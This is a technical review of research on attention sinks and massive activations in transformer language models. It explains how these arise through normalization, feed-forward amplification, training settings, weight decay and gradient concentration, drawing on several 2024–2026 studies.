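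The words before the run make little difference once the run is long enough. If five tokens come before it and all attention logits are equal, those five receive a third of the attention after 10 repetitions but only 1% after 500. Yona and colleagues proved more generally that, as the number of repetitions grows, the final vector of the last repeated token approaches the vector the token would have alone. In LLaMA2-7B, they compared the first attention block's output for a single word with its output for the same word repeated 500 times after a short prefix. The outputs converged for all four words they tried ("cat", "dog", "the" and "bla").

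The hidden-state norms of the repeated words also grew with more repetitions, until they were close to that of the BOS token. To find the neurons responsible, the researchers looked for those that added the largest vectors to the BOS token. They then set these neurons' activations to zero, which reduced the norms of both the BOS token and the repeated words. They also found similar patterns in LLaMA-1, LLaMA-3 and Mistral.

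These results are evidence against the idea that the model simply detects the first position, because the repeated words were hundreds of positions into the text and a BOS token already occupied the first one. They could also attend to many other tokens, so a token doesn't have to attend only to itself. As with a first token, attention gave them the value of a single word, almost unmixed with others. Li and colleagues interpret the result the same way, noting that averaging identical tokens does not reduce their variance. Yona and colleagues also created sinks with sequences of similar but not identical tokens, which suggests that the first layer's marking depends on how similar the words are and doesn't require exact repetition.

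### How periods and newlines imitate the first token

Periods and newlines can develop massive activations in the middle of ordinary text, where the words around them vary. Sun, Canziani and colleagues propose that these tokens attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, which isolates them from the surrounding words.

Their explanation depends on a step that the formula above left out. After dividing a vector by its root mean square, RMSNorm multiplies each entry by a learned scaling factor. The input vectors of delimiters point in nearly the same direction as the vector of these factors, so RMSNorm multiplies their largest entries by the largest factors, and the result is unusually long. The model computes both the token's query and its key from this result, so doubling its length quadruples the token's logit with itself but only doubles its logits with other tokens. When the logit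 with itself is positive, the extra length can therefore shift much of the token's attention to itself.

A delimiter then receives little besides its own value vector in several heads at once. Its attention output is close to M × h, as for a first token, and the next steps are the same. In LLaMA2-7B, the hidden states of the affected tokens differed before the block that writes the large values, but after it their pairwise cosine similarities were close to 1.

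This explanation fits the observations but has had less direct testing than the one for first tokens. It also doesn't explain why only the first period or newline develops massive activations in LLaMA2-7B. A second period has the same input vector as the first, so its scaling factors should have the same effect.

### One layer or several

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, trace massive activations to a single layer, which they call the Massive Emergence Layer. In Qwen3-4B this is layer 7. Before that layer, the first token's hidden state has about the same magnitude as those of other tokens. At layer 7, the normalization before the feed-forward block produces a much longer vector for the first token than for other tokens, and the feed-forward block amplifies it further. The values grow several hundredfold from the previous layer.

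Shi and colleagues attribute massive activations to normalization and the feed-forward block together, with the feed-forward block as the main cause. They found that the first token's normalized vector was concentrated in dimensions with large scaling factors. Their account differs from that of Sun, Canziani and colleagues partly because the two groups count the scaling factors in different places. Every RMSNorm feeds straight into a matrix multiplication, so Sun, Canziani and colleagues folded the scaling factors into the feed-forward block's weights. Their quadratic form therefore already includes the effect that Shi and colleagues attribute to normalization.

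Shi found that in Qwen3-4B, the first token's hidden state after layer 7 pointed in nearly the same direction across different texts and changed little over the following layers. A fixed BOS token would make the similarity across texts automatic, but Qwen3-4B doesn't start its input with one. The first word varied, so layer 7 must have removed most of the differences.

Earlier work had found the same stability across layers with a BOS token. According to Shi and colleagues, *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) described the BOS token's hidden state as lying in a "dark subspace" of directions that have little influence on the predicted word. A model can store very large numbers in these directions without pushing its predictions towards particular words. Gu and colleagues later reproduced the large hidden-state norms that Cancedda had reported.

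Massive activations come from a single layer in many models, but not all. Qwen2.5-7B writes them in blocks 8 and 10, which belong to layers 4 and 5. The single-layer account also explains only how layer 7 amplifies a first token that already differs from the others. That difference has to come from attention in an earlier layer. In LLaMA2-7B, the difference arises and is amplified in neighbouring layers. In Qwen3-4B, several layers lie between the first attention block and the amplifier, so the signal's path through them is less clear.

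If a difference in variance starts the process, removing it during training should prevent much of the growth. The single-layer account doesn't make this prediction. Li and colleagues trained models with an extra normalization step that gives each head's output a standard scale at every position. They measured the ratio of the first token's largest entry to the average magnitude of its entries. Averaged over all layers and four training runs, this ratio fell from 82.67 to 33.74. This is the direction the variance account predicts, but a considerable imbalance remained, and the models had only 152 million parameters.

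### A different circuit in GPT-2

GPT-2 can identify the first position without relying on mixing, because it learns a position embedding that only the first token receives. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) traced how the smallest version of the model, with 124 million parameters, uses this embedding.

The first feed-forward block transforms the position embedding into a vector with extreme values in dimensions 138, 378 and 447, each more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. Later layers use these values through the query bias, a constant vector that GPT-2 adds to every query. The attention logit for token j then contains the term

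query bias · (key weights × hidden state of token j)

This term is the same whichever token is attending. Together, the key weights and the query bias weight the three extreme dimensions heavily, so the term is large for the first token and raises that token's logit for every query.

Ran-Milo and colleagues tested each part of this circuit on 300 texts of 40 tokens, drawn from film reviews, mathematics problems and computer code. They measured the attention from tokens in the second half of each text to the first position, averaged over heads in layers 4 to 11.

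| Change to the model | Average attention to the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Zero the first token's word embedding | 0.561 |
| Give the first token the second position's embedding | 0.017 |
| Swap the transformed position signals of tokens 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
| Swap the untransformed position signals instead | 0.557 |
| Set all query biases to zero | 0.251 |
| Skip all feed-forward blocks | 0.283 |
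| Zero the key weights for the three extreme dimensions | 0.367 |
| Zero the key weights for three random dimensions | 0.563 |

If attention were spread evenly, the first position would receive about 0.034, so swapping the transformed signals removed nearly all of the excess. Removing the word made no difference. The first token kept 45% of its usual attention without query biases and 65% without the key weights for the extreme dimensions, so the three parts don't account for the whole sink. Ran-Milo and colleagues acknowledge that other mechanisms contribute.

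Llama-2 has strong sinks even though it has no learned position embeddings or query biases. Other models have sinks without feed-forward blocks or without any position encoding. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that no single part of the GPT-2 circuit is necessary and that sinks form during training from whatever components an architecture provides. A method that removes sinks from GPT-2 by targeting its query biases would therefore not apply to Llama-2.

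### Training with other feed-forward blocks

The dispensability argument is about sinks, and a model could have sinks without massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested the feed-forward block's role in massive activations more directly. They trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, varying only the feed-forward design. One model used the older GeLU design, in which neurons have no separate gate. Another had a single linear layer in place of each feed-forward block, and a third had an additional attention block there instead.

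| Design | Largest activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| GeLU | 3,369 | 69.3% | 10.1 |
| Single linear layer | 688 | 58.9% | 12.5 |
| Attention only | 637 | 73.9% | 10.8 |

Very large activations appeared in all four models. The difference between the SwiGLU and GeLU models' maximums is probably unimportant, since halving the learning rate lowered the SwiGLU model's maximum from 3,818 to 2,251. A more meaningful difference is that the SwiGLU and GeLU models produced most of the growth in a single step, whereas the linear and attention-only models built it up gradually over several layers.

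Llama and Qwen models therefore produce massive activations with the quadratic amplifier, but other designs can produce them too. A linear layer can't multiply two functions of its input, so the model that used it must have reached 688 in another way. The sudden jump at one layer also depends on the design, as do neuron 7890 in LLaMA2-7B and the position signal in GPT-2. The more general factors are a residual stream that preserves whatever blocks add to it and some way of distinguishing the first token. In models with a causal mask, attention always distinguishes the first token, because it is the only one that never receives information from another.

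## How the attention sink forms, with and without massive activations

In LLaMA2-7B, the attention block of layer 3 is the first to receive the massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues compared attention before and after this point on a multiple-choice exam prompt, and found that from layer 3 onwards most attention went to the two tokens with massive activations. The timing suggests that the massive activations produce the sink. Their size alone can't do this, because the attention block normalizes its input before computing queries and keys.

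### From a massive activation to a sparse vector

Across 100 texts, the two massive activations in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,556.8 and −1,507.0. Take a hidden state with these two entries and 4,094 others equal to 0.2. Its squared entries add up to about 8.81 million, of which the 4,094 ordinary entries contribute only 164. The root mean square is therefore √(8,810,000 / 4,096), or about 46.4, and RMSNorm gives

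2,556.8 / 46.4 ≈ 55.1

−1,507.0 / 46.4 ≈ −32.5

0.2 / 46.4 ≈ 0.004

The result is a sparse vector, with two large entries and almost nothing elsewhere. The other 4,094 entries, including any information they carry about the word, now make up 0.002% of the vector's squared length. Doubling both massive activations would leave the 55.1 and the −32.5 unchanged and halve the 0.004. Once the massive activations are large enough, further growth hardly changes the attention block's input. This may be why, when Sun, Canziani and colleagues switched off weight decay, the largest activation tripled but the number of sinks did not increase.

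After normalization, tokens with massive activations of different sizes also have nearly the same vector. The four largest magnitudes in one hidden state of LLaMA2-7B were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477.3. They appear to be one pair from each of two tokens, since 2,622/1,547 and 802/477.3 are both about 1.7. Normalization turns the first pair into 55.1 and 32.5 and the second into 55.0 and 32.7, although the first pair was originally more than three times as large.

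The values also vary from text to text, with standard deviations of 141.0 and 83.0, or 5.5% of each mean. If both rise and fall together, normalization removes the variation. Even if one rose by 5.5% while the other fell by 5.5%, the cosine similarity to the average vector would be 0.999.

This calculation leaves out RMSNorm's learned scaling factors, which can change the result. In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) studied LLaMA3.1-8B, where the BOS token differs clearly from other tokens in about 16 to 32 dimensions. The scaling factors shrink the BOS token's large entries back to an ordinary size. Its remaining entries stay closer to zero than those of other tokens, so its vector is small in almost every dimension.

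### A key with a fixed direction

A head computes a token's key by multiplying the normalized vector by its key matrix, which has one row for each dimension of the residual stream. For a massive-activation token in LLaMA2-7B, only two rows matter:

k_sink ≈ 55.1 × r₁ − 32.5 × r₂

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rows for the two dimensions with massive activations, including the scaling factors. Each row has 128 entries, but the key lies in the plane that the two rows span. Because the coefficients 55.1 and −32.5 hardly change, the key is nearly the same vector every time. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the keys of tokens with massive activations usually occupy one or two dimensions of the head's space. The keys of ordinary tokens draw on thousands of rows and spread out much more.

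Every head in a layer receives the same sparse vector, yet only some become sink heads. The difference lies in their queries. Let q̄ be a head's average query and d(i) the amount by which token i's query departs from it. The logit between token i and the sink is then

logit(i, sink) = (q̄ · k_sink + d(i) · k_sink) / √128

The first term is the same for every query. If it is well above the logits of ordinary keys, the head attends to the sink in almost any text. If it is small or negative, the fixed key has no advantage and the head distributes its attention by content. Training adjusts each head's query and key matrices separately, so the term can be large in one head and small in another. The second term lets a head attend to the sink more from some tokens than from others.

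GPT-2's query bias supplies much of this constant part, but in Llama models it must come from something ordinary hidden states share. Peng and colleagues note that hidden states have a clear directional bias in common, which would be enough for a query matrix to produce the constant part.

To show the difference between heads, Sun, Canziani and colleagues plotted the queries and keys of one sink head and one non-sink head with t-SNE, a method for mapping vectors to two dimensions that is designed to keep neighbours together. In the sink head, the sink's keys lay closer to the queries than ordinary keys did. In the non-sink head, both kinds of key were about equally far from the queries. The plot illustrates the explanation but is a weak test of it, because logits depend on dot products, which t-SNE doesn't preserve.

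### Short keys at a favourable angle

Gu and colleagues had measured the relevant quantities in LLaMA3-8B in 2024. The definition of cosine similarity links them:

q · k = |q| × |k| × cos θ

From about layer 2, the first token's hidden state had a far larger norm than those of other tokens, but its keys and values had much smaller norms than average. The product of the query and key norms was therefore comparatively small for the sink. Its logits were still much higher than those of other tokens because the cosine between query and key was large, so the sink depends on the key's direction rather than its norm.

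The longest hidden state yields some of the shortest keys. Normalization removes the hidden state's length, so there is no reason to expect a long key. The key is probably short because of the scaling factors that Peng and colleagues describe. If these factors shrink the few large entries and all the others are close to zero, the whole input to the key and value matrices is small.

A short key can still get most of the attention because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun, Chen and colleagues found that the logits for massive-activation tokens were only slightly positive, averaged over the heads of a layer, while many others were negative. Suppose the sink has a logit of 1 and 99 other tokens have logits of −5. The sink then gets about 80% of the attention. Even a key of length zero, with a logit of 0, would get 60%. The sink therefore forms partly because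 queries point away from ordinary keys.

*Attention Needs to Focus* (Fu, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast. The sink token's hidden state had much higher variance than those of other tokens, while its value vector had much lower variance than theirs. The difference in value vectors does not affect how much attention the sink receives.

Experiments with repeated tokens show that a massive activation doesn't attract attention on its own. Gu and colleagues fed models sequences made of one repeated token. The sink ratio fell to zero in LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B, compared with 90% and 91% for sequences of random tokens. They proved that identical tokens have identical hidden states in models without absolute position embeddings, provided the run starts at the first position. Every token then has massive activations, so they no longer distinguish the first token from the rest.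 If 64 tokens with the same key shared the attention equally, the first would receive an average of about 7%, far below the 30% threshold.

GPT-2 XL still had a sink ratio of 62% in this test, which makes sense because its position embeddings keep the repeated tokens distinct. Fu and colleagues also found that the sink persisted in GPT-2 but vanished in Llama 2 and in Bloom, which encodes only relative distance. A sink needs a key that differs from the other keys, and massive activations help only when few tokens have them.

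### Training without massive activations

The sink and the massive activation nearly always occur together in finished models, so observing those models can't show whether the sink needs the massive activation. Sun, Canziani and colleagues therefore trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch again, this time changing only the normalization. They give the training budget as 100 billion tokens, but their listed settings of 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens come to 10 billion. They measured sinks on 64-token texts with the usual threshold of 0.3, but counted a head as having a sink if any position in the first half of the text exceeded it.

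Their first alternative, sandwich normalization, also normalizes what a block writes:

new vector = old vector + RMSNorm(block(RMSNorm(old vector)))

With scaling factors of 1, RMSNorm in a model with 4,096 dimensions can't output an entry above 64 (√4,096). No block could then add more than 64 to any dimension, so a value of 2,622 could not appear in a single step.

A second design still normalizes the block's output, but normalizes only the queries and keys instead of the block's input. It borrows from the OLMo models, including OLMo-2-7B, the model in which Owen and colleagues found no massive activations.

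The third replaces RMSNorm with DynamicTanh, which squashes each entry separately with an S-shaped function. If that function is tanh(0.5x), an entry of 2,556.8 becomes 1 and one of 0.2 becomes 0.1. The two massive entries together then have a length of 1.4, compared with 6.4 for the other 4,094. Each entry's result depends on that entry alone, so a huge value can't push the others towards zero, and the massive activation no longer leads to a sparse vector.

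| Normalization | Sink ratio | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm (baseline) | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Sandwich | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
| Sandwich, queries and keys | 42.0% | 92 | 10.0 |
| DynamicTanh | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |

The largest activation fell by 86% to 98%, while the sink ratio barely changed in two models and rose in the third. All three models predicted text at least as well as the baseline. The row for queries and keys is the clearest evidence that a sink can form without massive activations, because its peak of 92 is below the threshold of 100. The other two peaks, 520 and 153, are above the threshold, so whether those models have massive activations depends on their median values. The small differences between sink ratios mean little, because changing only the learning rate moved the baseline's ratio by more.

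Sun, Canziani and colleagues take the result of normalizing only the queries and keys as confirmation that models grow massive activations mainly to influence queries and keys. Another possible explanation is that training avoids massive activations in this design because they would do damage, whatever purpose they serve in other designs. The value vectors are not normalized, so a massive activation would enter them at full size and could outweigh everything else that a head passes on.

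Other experiments also provide evidence that sinks can form without massive activations. Gu and colleagues trained a small model, with about 60 million parameters, that normalizes the residual stream itself after each block. Its sink ratio was 13.5%, compared with 18.2% for the pre-norm version. This is weaker evidence, because very large values still appeared just before the normalization. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* describes earlier work on V-scale, a modification that weakens the gradients flowing through the value vectors during training. V-scale shrank the massive activations but did not remove the sinks.

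Models can also develop massive activations but few sinks, as happened when Sun, Canziani and colleagues computed the training loss only on tokens far into a text. *Anatomy of Massive Activations and Attention Sinks*, the conference version of their work, therefore calls the usual overlap between the two "largely an architectural artifact" and names pre-norm as the design choice that enables it.

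Shi and colleagues argue the opposite, that massive activations cause sinks. In the models they studied, sinks consistently appeared in the layers after the massive activations did. Their method for reducing the effect made the sink much less dominant but didn't remove it. This account is reasonable for a trained pre-norm model, whose heads have learned to use the sparse vector. As a claim about transformers in general, it conflicts with the retrained models, which have sinks without massive activations.

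### Room for a separate key

If a sink depends on a key that points in a different direction from the others, it should form more easily in a head with more dimensions. The cosine between two random vectors typically has a magnitude of about 0.35 when they have 8 entries and about 0.09 when they have 128, so in a small head, a query that aligns with the sink's key will often align with ordinary keys too. Reserving one dimension for the sink also takes up an eighth of an 8-dimensional head but less than a hundredth of a 128-dimensional one.

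Sun, Canziani and colleagues varied the head dimension in two ways. They first kept 32 heads per layer, so smaller heads also made the attention block smaller. They then kept the total width at 4,096 and divided it into more or fewer heads.

| Head dimension | Sink ratio, 32 heads | Perplexity | Sink ratio, fixed total width | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.1% | 11.3 | 11.0% | 10.7 |
| 16 | 9.8% | 10.8 | 30.8% | 10.4 |
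| 32 | 27.9% | 10.5 | 41.1% | 10.3 |
| 64 | 37.7% | 10.3 | 44.1% | 10.2 |
| 128 | 46.0% | 10.1 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| 256 | not tested | not tested | 52.1% | 10.1 |

The sink ratio rose with head dimension in both series. The number of heads mattered less. At a dimension of 128, going from 8 heads to 32 raised the ratio only from 37.1% to 46.0%. Gu and colleagues had found that changing the multi-head design did not stop sinks from emerging in their small models. The two results are compatible if the design affects how many heads have a sink but not whether sinks form.

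Models with small heads also predicted text worse, and poor training alone might reduce the number of sinks, but this is unlikely to explain the whole trend. The model with linear layers in place of feed-forward blocks had a higher perplexity than any model in the table, yet a larger share of its heads had sinks than of the baseline's.

The ratio can also mislead because it is a share of heads, and the number of heads differs between models. At a fixed total width, the model with 8-dimensional heads has 512 of them in each of 32 layers, so its 11.0% amounts to about 1,800 sink heads, compared with about 470 for the baseline's 46.0%. Small heads can clearly form sinks, but a smaller share of them do. The trend fits the geometric explanation, although the experiment changed only the space available and did not measure how far apart the keys were.

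### Other ways to set the first token apart

Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the DynamicTanh model still used the first token as its sink, which they attribute to unspecified "alternative strategies". Work on other models suggests what such a strategy could be.

One possibility is that the token is recognizable from the start. Peng and colleagues measured sink ratios in LLaMA3.1-8B with and without a BOS token, averaging over all layers, all but the first, and all but the first two. The ratios for the first and second layers can be calculated from these averages. With the BOS token, about 37% of heads in the first layer and 99% in the second had a sink at the first position. Without it, both figures were close to zero. From the third layer on, the ratio averaged about 95% either way. The second-layer figures for two smaller Llama 3.2 models are almost the same.

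In the closely related LLaMA3-8B, Gu and colleagues saw large hidden states appear at about layer 2. If the BOS token also acquires its massive activations there, nearly every head in the second layer attends to it before it has them, because the layer's attention comes before its feed-forward block. The BOS token has its own learned input vector, which is the same in every text, so heads can learn to match its key directly. An ordinary word in first position has no such vector, and in these models it becomes a sink only after the amplification.

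However, even an ordinary first word differs from later tokens before the amplification. Peng and colleagues report that its hidden state already tends towards a stable direction after the first layer. In LLaMA3.1-8B, the first layer's attention output was also longer at the first position (0.87) than at index 8 (0.66) or index 64 (0.59), because averaging many value vectors shortens the result. A model that can't produce massive activations might learn to use this difference directly.

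Peng and colleagues also built a distinct first token into the architecture. Their "force-sink masking" reserves a small set of dimensions for the first position. At every layer, it zeroes all other dimensions for the first token and the reserved ones for every other token. The first token's key then comes from rows of the key matrix that no other token uses, much as it does after a massive activation, but without needing large values.

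The models had roughly 1.4 billion parameters and were trained on 20 billion tokens at three learning rates. Masking raised the sink ratio at each rate, from 54% to 71%, from 68% to 75% and from 33% to 76%. It also suppressed extreme values in the hidden states more than the other methods tested, and raised the average score on six language tasks by about two points at each learning rate. A separate set of dimensions is therefore enough to produce a strong sink. Because the mask imposes this separation, the experiment can't show that a model would learn it without the mask.

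Pre-norm models may favour massive activations because large vectors are hard to disturb. Peng and colleagues worked out how a small change δ in a hidden state affects its normalized version. Any part of δ that points along the hidden state has no effect, and the part at right angles to it shrinks by the root mean square r:

change in normalized vector ≈ δ_perpendicular / r

In the example at the start of this section, r is 46.4 for the first token, which has the massive activation, and would be 0.2 for a token whose entries were all 0.2. The same disturbance would therefore move the first token's normalized vector about 230 times less. Its key would then stay almost fixed while training changed the rest of the model, giving the heads a steady target. The formula shows that large values would have this benefit, but not that they grow because of it. In the models trained with sandwich normalization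 or DynamicTanh, something else must keep the sink's key distinct, and the published measurements don't show whether it is the first token's unmixed attention output or some other signal.

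## When sinks and massive activations appear during training

A transformer starts with random weights and develops attention sinks during training. To find out when sinks appear, Gu and colleagues trained small Llama-style models from scratch in 2024. Their default model had 10 layers with eight heads each and about 60 million parameters, excluding the input and output embeddings. They trained it for 20,000 steps of 1 million tokens each on a sample of 5 billion tokens, so it saw each text about four times.

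Sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and became more common as training went on, reaching a final sink ratio of 18.2%. A model with 1 billion parameters reached 45.1%, still far below LLaMA2-7B's 92%.

### Updates, data and the choice of sink

The learning rate sets the size of each weight update. In the four runs below, Gu and colleagues halved it from one run to the next and doubled the number of steps to compensate.

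| Learning rate | Steps | Sink ratio | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0008 | 10,000 | 23.4% | 3.79 |
| 0.0004 | 20,000 | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| 0.0002 | 40,000 | 16.8% | 3.68 |
| 0.0001 | 80,000 | 6.3% | 3.67 |

Lower learning rates produced fewer sinks, even though these models predicted new text better. At any given learning rate, longer training produced more sinks. At a rate of 0.0008, training for 20,000 steps instead of 10,000 raised the sink ratio to 32.2%. Batch size had little effect on the ratio, which stayed between 16% and 18% for batches of 250,000 to 2 million tokens, while the loss fell from 3.92 to 3.68.

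The amount of distinct text did matter. Gu and colleagues kept the number of training steps fixed and cut the sample to as little as 50 million tokens, which the model then saw about 400 times. With 50 or 100 million tokens, the sink ratio stayed below 1%. They attribute this to the small amount of data rather than to overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training text and gets worse on new text. But these models began to overfit between steps 1,000 and 2,000, when sinks normally appear, so the experiment doesn't separate the two causes well.

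The data also affect which token becomes the sink. Replacing the first token of every training sequence with a random one raised the sink ratio to 27.0%. Randomizing the first two tokens moved the sink to the second, with a ratio of 14.1% compared with 2.0% for the first. Visibility alone can't explain this move, because every token that can attend to the second token can also attend to the first. Placing the same token first, second or third in every sequence had a much larger effect, with between 69% and 74% of heads using that token as their sink.

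The sink's position also depends on which tokens the model has to predict. Language models normally predict every token except the first. When Gu and colleagues excluded the first five tokens from prediction and adapted the attention mask, the sink and the massive activations formed on one of those five. Restricting attention to a short window of recent tokens prevented sinks. With longer windows, tokens near the start used the first token as their sink, but later tokens did not use the oldest token in their window as one. This agrees with the streaming experiment, where the oldest token left in the cache could not replace the first.

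### Why peak size doesn't follow the sink ratio

All of these models learned with AdamW, an optimizer that changes each weight w at every step as follows:

new w = w − η × (u + λ × w)

Here η is the learning rate, u is the gradient divided by its recent typical size, and λ is the weight decay coefficient. The term λ × w pulls every weight towards zero. In the 60-million-parameter models, the sink ratio was 15.2% without weight decay, 18.2% at the default of 0.1 and 41.1% at 0.5. At 5.0, the model barely learned and had almost no sinks. Sinks therefore form without weight decay, but a moderate amount makes them more common.

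Sun, Canziani and colleagues varied the same kinds of settings in their 7-billion-parameter model and also recorded the largest activation. Their baseline used a learning rate of 0.0003, weight decay of 0.1 and a stated budget of 100 billion tokens.

| Change from the baseline | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Learning rate divided by 4 | 11.8 | 18.6% | 1,447 |
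| Learning rate doubled | 10.0 | 51.5% | 3,773 |
| Learning rate multiplied by 4 | 10.2 | 39.2% | 2,723 |
| Learning rate held constant instead of decaying | 10.7 | 56.8% | 2,870 |
| Longer memory for typical gradient size (β₂ = 0.999) | 10.7 | 20.9% | 1,855 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| 200 billion tokens | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |

Apart from the run with a constant learning rate, the models with lower perplexity had higher sink ratios. Sun, Canziani and colleagues therefore consider the sink ratio a proxy for how healthy the optimization was. They count the constant learning rate among the favourable settings, but it made perplexity worse. There are more exceptions among the small models, where weight decay of 0.5 more than doubled the sinks but raised the loss from 3.73 to 3.80, and the slowest learning rate in the first table gave the lowest loss and the fewest sinks.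 As long as training stays stable, the sink ratio probably reflects the number and size of the updates, and more or larger updates often lead to better predictions.

The largest activation doesn't follow either measure. Doubling the training budget cut the largest activation by more than half but raised the sink ratio, while removing weight decay tripled the activation and lowered the ratio. This is probably because each head has to learn separately to point its queries towards the sink's key, while a massive activation only has to be large enough to dominate its own vector. Once it does, normalization cancels nearly all further growth, so its exact size has little effect on predictions and can depend on the details of the optimizer.

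### What stops the growth

*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* examines those details in a 51-million-parameter model trained on about 2 billion tokens, and in saved checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The usual threshold of 100 doesn't suit such small models, so the researchers tracked the largest entry in the sink token's hidden state, whatever its size.

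Which dimension carries this entry depends on the random seed. In the 51-million-parameter model, it was dimension 207 with one seed and 263 with another. Three Pythia-410m models that differed only in their seeds had no dimension in common among their top three. The top dimensions are set early in training. In one of these models, the eventual top three already ranked highest by about step 4,000 of 143,000.

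The researchers explain the entry's later size as a balance between gradients and weight decay. Let m be the size of the massive activation. While it grows, m is roughly proportional to the length of the weights that write it. Updates lengthen these weights, and weight decay shortens them in proportion to their length. If the lengthening push weakens as c/m, where c collects the constants, growth stops when

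c / m = λ × m, which gives m = √(c / λ)

Quadrupling the weight decay λ should therefore halve the peak. In runs with λ between 0.05 and 0.4, the peak was proportional to λ raised to a power between −0.51 and −0.57, close to the predicted −0.5. But the form c/m was chosen to match this result, so the agreement doesn't test the formula. The growth before the peak gives more independent support. When there is little decay, a push of c/m makes the squared length of the weights grow at a constant rate, so the length should grow with the square root of time, and it did.

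They tested the role of weight decay directly by resuming training near the peak, with and without it, for 8,000 steps at a constant learning rate. The median magnitude of the sink token's entries kept rising without weight decay and fell by 11% with it. The massive activation itself only levelled off in the run with weight decay.

The phrase "weight-decay-driven growth" in the study's subtitle is misleading, because weight decay ends the growth rather than causing it. In both studies weight decay limits the massive activation, and without it the largest activation in the 7-billion-parameter model rose to 12,275. When λ is zero, the formula gives no finite peak, and the small model reached none during the observed steps, so 12,275 may only be the size the activation had reached when training stopped.

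The reason massive activations shrink after the peak is less clear. In the small model, the massive activation fell from about 45 to about 37 even though the weights that write it grew from a length of 10.8 to 11.5, because the activation per unit of length fell from 4.2 to 3.2. The researchers did not find out why. The smaller maximum in the 200-billion-token run could reflect a similar decline, but we can't tell from the final values alone whether that model had passed a peak.

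The growth also depends on how AdamW rescales gradients. In Pythia-410m, the raw gradients pushed the relevant weights up by a fraction of about 0.0001, far too little to offset weight decay of 0.01. Once AdamW rescaled the gradients by their typical size, the push exceeded the decay for the largest dimensions and stayed near zero for randomly chosen ones. Gu and colleagues report that in very simple transformers, replacing Adam with plain gradient descent removed the massive activations but left the sinks.

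### From many large dimensions to a few

In the last stage in the Pythia models, a few very large dimensions separate from the rest. At step 16,000 of Pythia-410m, the top three dimensions accounted for 55% of the sink token's squared length. By step 143,000 they accounted for 99%, because most of the other large dimensions had shrunk, at different times. The model therefore had a sink well before the sink token's vector became as sparse as in finished Llama models.

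The leading dimensions are partly redundant. At step 16,000, removing any one of the top three lowered the average attention on the sink by 0.004 to 0.015, but removing all three lowered it by 0.08, about three times the sum of the individual effects.

The study calls this process competitive consolidation, but the total is not fixed, since the dimensions that grew gained about 2.9 times as much as the others lost. The researchers found no property that predicts which dimensions stay large. The gradient push was similar for those that later collapsed. The 51-million-parameter model never reached this stage. Its eight largest entries all declined together, to between 78% and 89% of their peak size.

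### The gradient account

Weight decay explains where growth stops but not why a model produces such large values at all. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, look for the reason in backpropagation, which passes gradients from the output back through the layers. Attention weights carry values forward and gradients backward. For one head, the gradient that reaches the sink's value vector is

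gradient for v_sink = sum over i of α(i, sink) × g(i)

where g(i) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's output for token i. Suppose each of 2,048 tokens gives the sink half of its attention. The weights then add up to 1,024. If all the gradients are the same, the sink receives 1,024 times the gradient of a single token. If they are unrelated and equally long, it typically receives about 23 times as much (√(2,048 × 0.5²)).

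Chen and colleagues call this concentration a gradient sink. They compared the gradient at the first token's normalized attention input with the average over the next 31 tokens, both in models they trained and in four finished models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The median ratio was typically between 10 and 100. Most of the excess came through the values and some through the keys. None came through the first token's query, because that token attends only to itself, so changing its query can't change its attention.

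RMSNorm weakens these gradients before they rejoin the residual stream. Its derivative contains the factor 1/r, where r is the root mean square of the hidden state. A massive activation makes r large, so it shrinks the sink's gradient by the same factor that makes the hidden state hard to disturb in the forward pass. Chen and colleagues conclude that massive activations develop in response to gradient sinks and keep the gradients in the residual stream stable. In their measurements, the first token's gradients grew most inside the attention block and shrank most in the normalization, so the gradient in the residual stream changed little in most layers.

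If this account is right, weakening the gradients in another way should make massive activations smaller. Chen and colleagues tested this with V-scale, which replaces every value vector v with

|v|² / (|v|² + C) × v

where C is a learned constant for each head. Long value vectors pass almost unchanged. Short ones, such as those of sinks, shrink along with their gradients. If |v|² is a ninth of C, the gradient falls to 10% in directions perpendicular to v and to 28% along it. The attention weights in the same layer don't change, because they depend only on queries and keys.

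In a model with 300 million parameters, V-scale lowered the median gradient-sink ratio from 40.3 to 5.6. Sinks remained and became slightly stronger in several layers, but the norm of the first token's hidden state fell sharply. The largest reduction was in the output of the feed-forward blocks, which V-scale doesn't alter directly. A 1-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text was almost the same as the baseline's (22.83 and 22.84). When the researchers stored activations in 8 bits with a fixed step size, it kept much more of its ability to retrieve facts from long texts than the baseline did.

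V-scale also shortens the value vectors in the forward pass, which could itself affect the massive activations. The researchers therefore trained another 300-million-parameter model that used the original values in the forward pass and applied V-scale only to the gradients. Its massive activations shrank by a similar amount while substantial sinks remained, so changing the gradients is enough to produce the effect.

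The life-cycle study checked the 1/r relation by removing large dimensions one at a time from its small model. The product of r and the gradient stayed nearly constant, as the theory predicts, but removing the massive activation changed r by only about 5%, so the test covered a narrow range of r. Because r depends on the whole vector, the relation can't explain why only a few dimensions become so large. It also doesn't set an upper limit on their size, since an activation larger than necessary would still keep gradients small.

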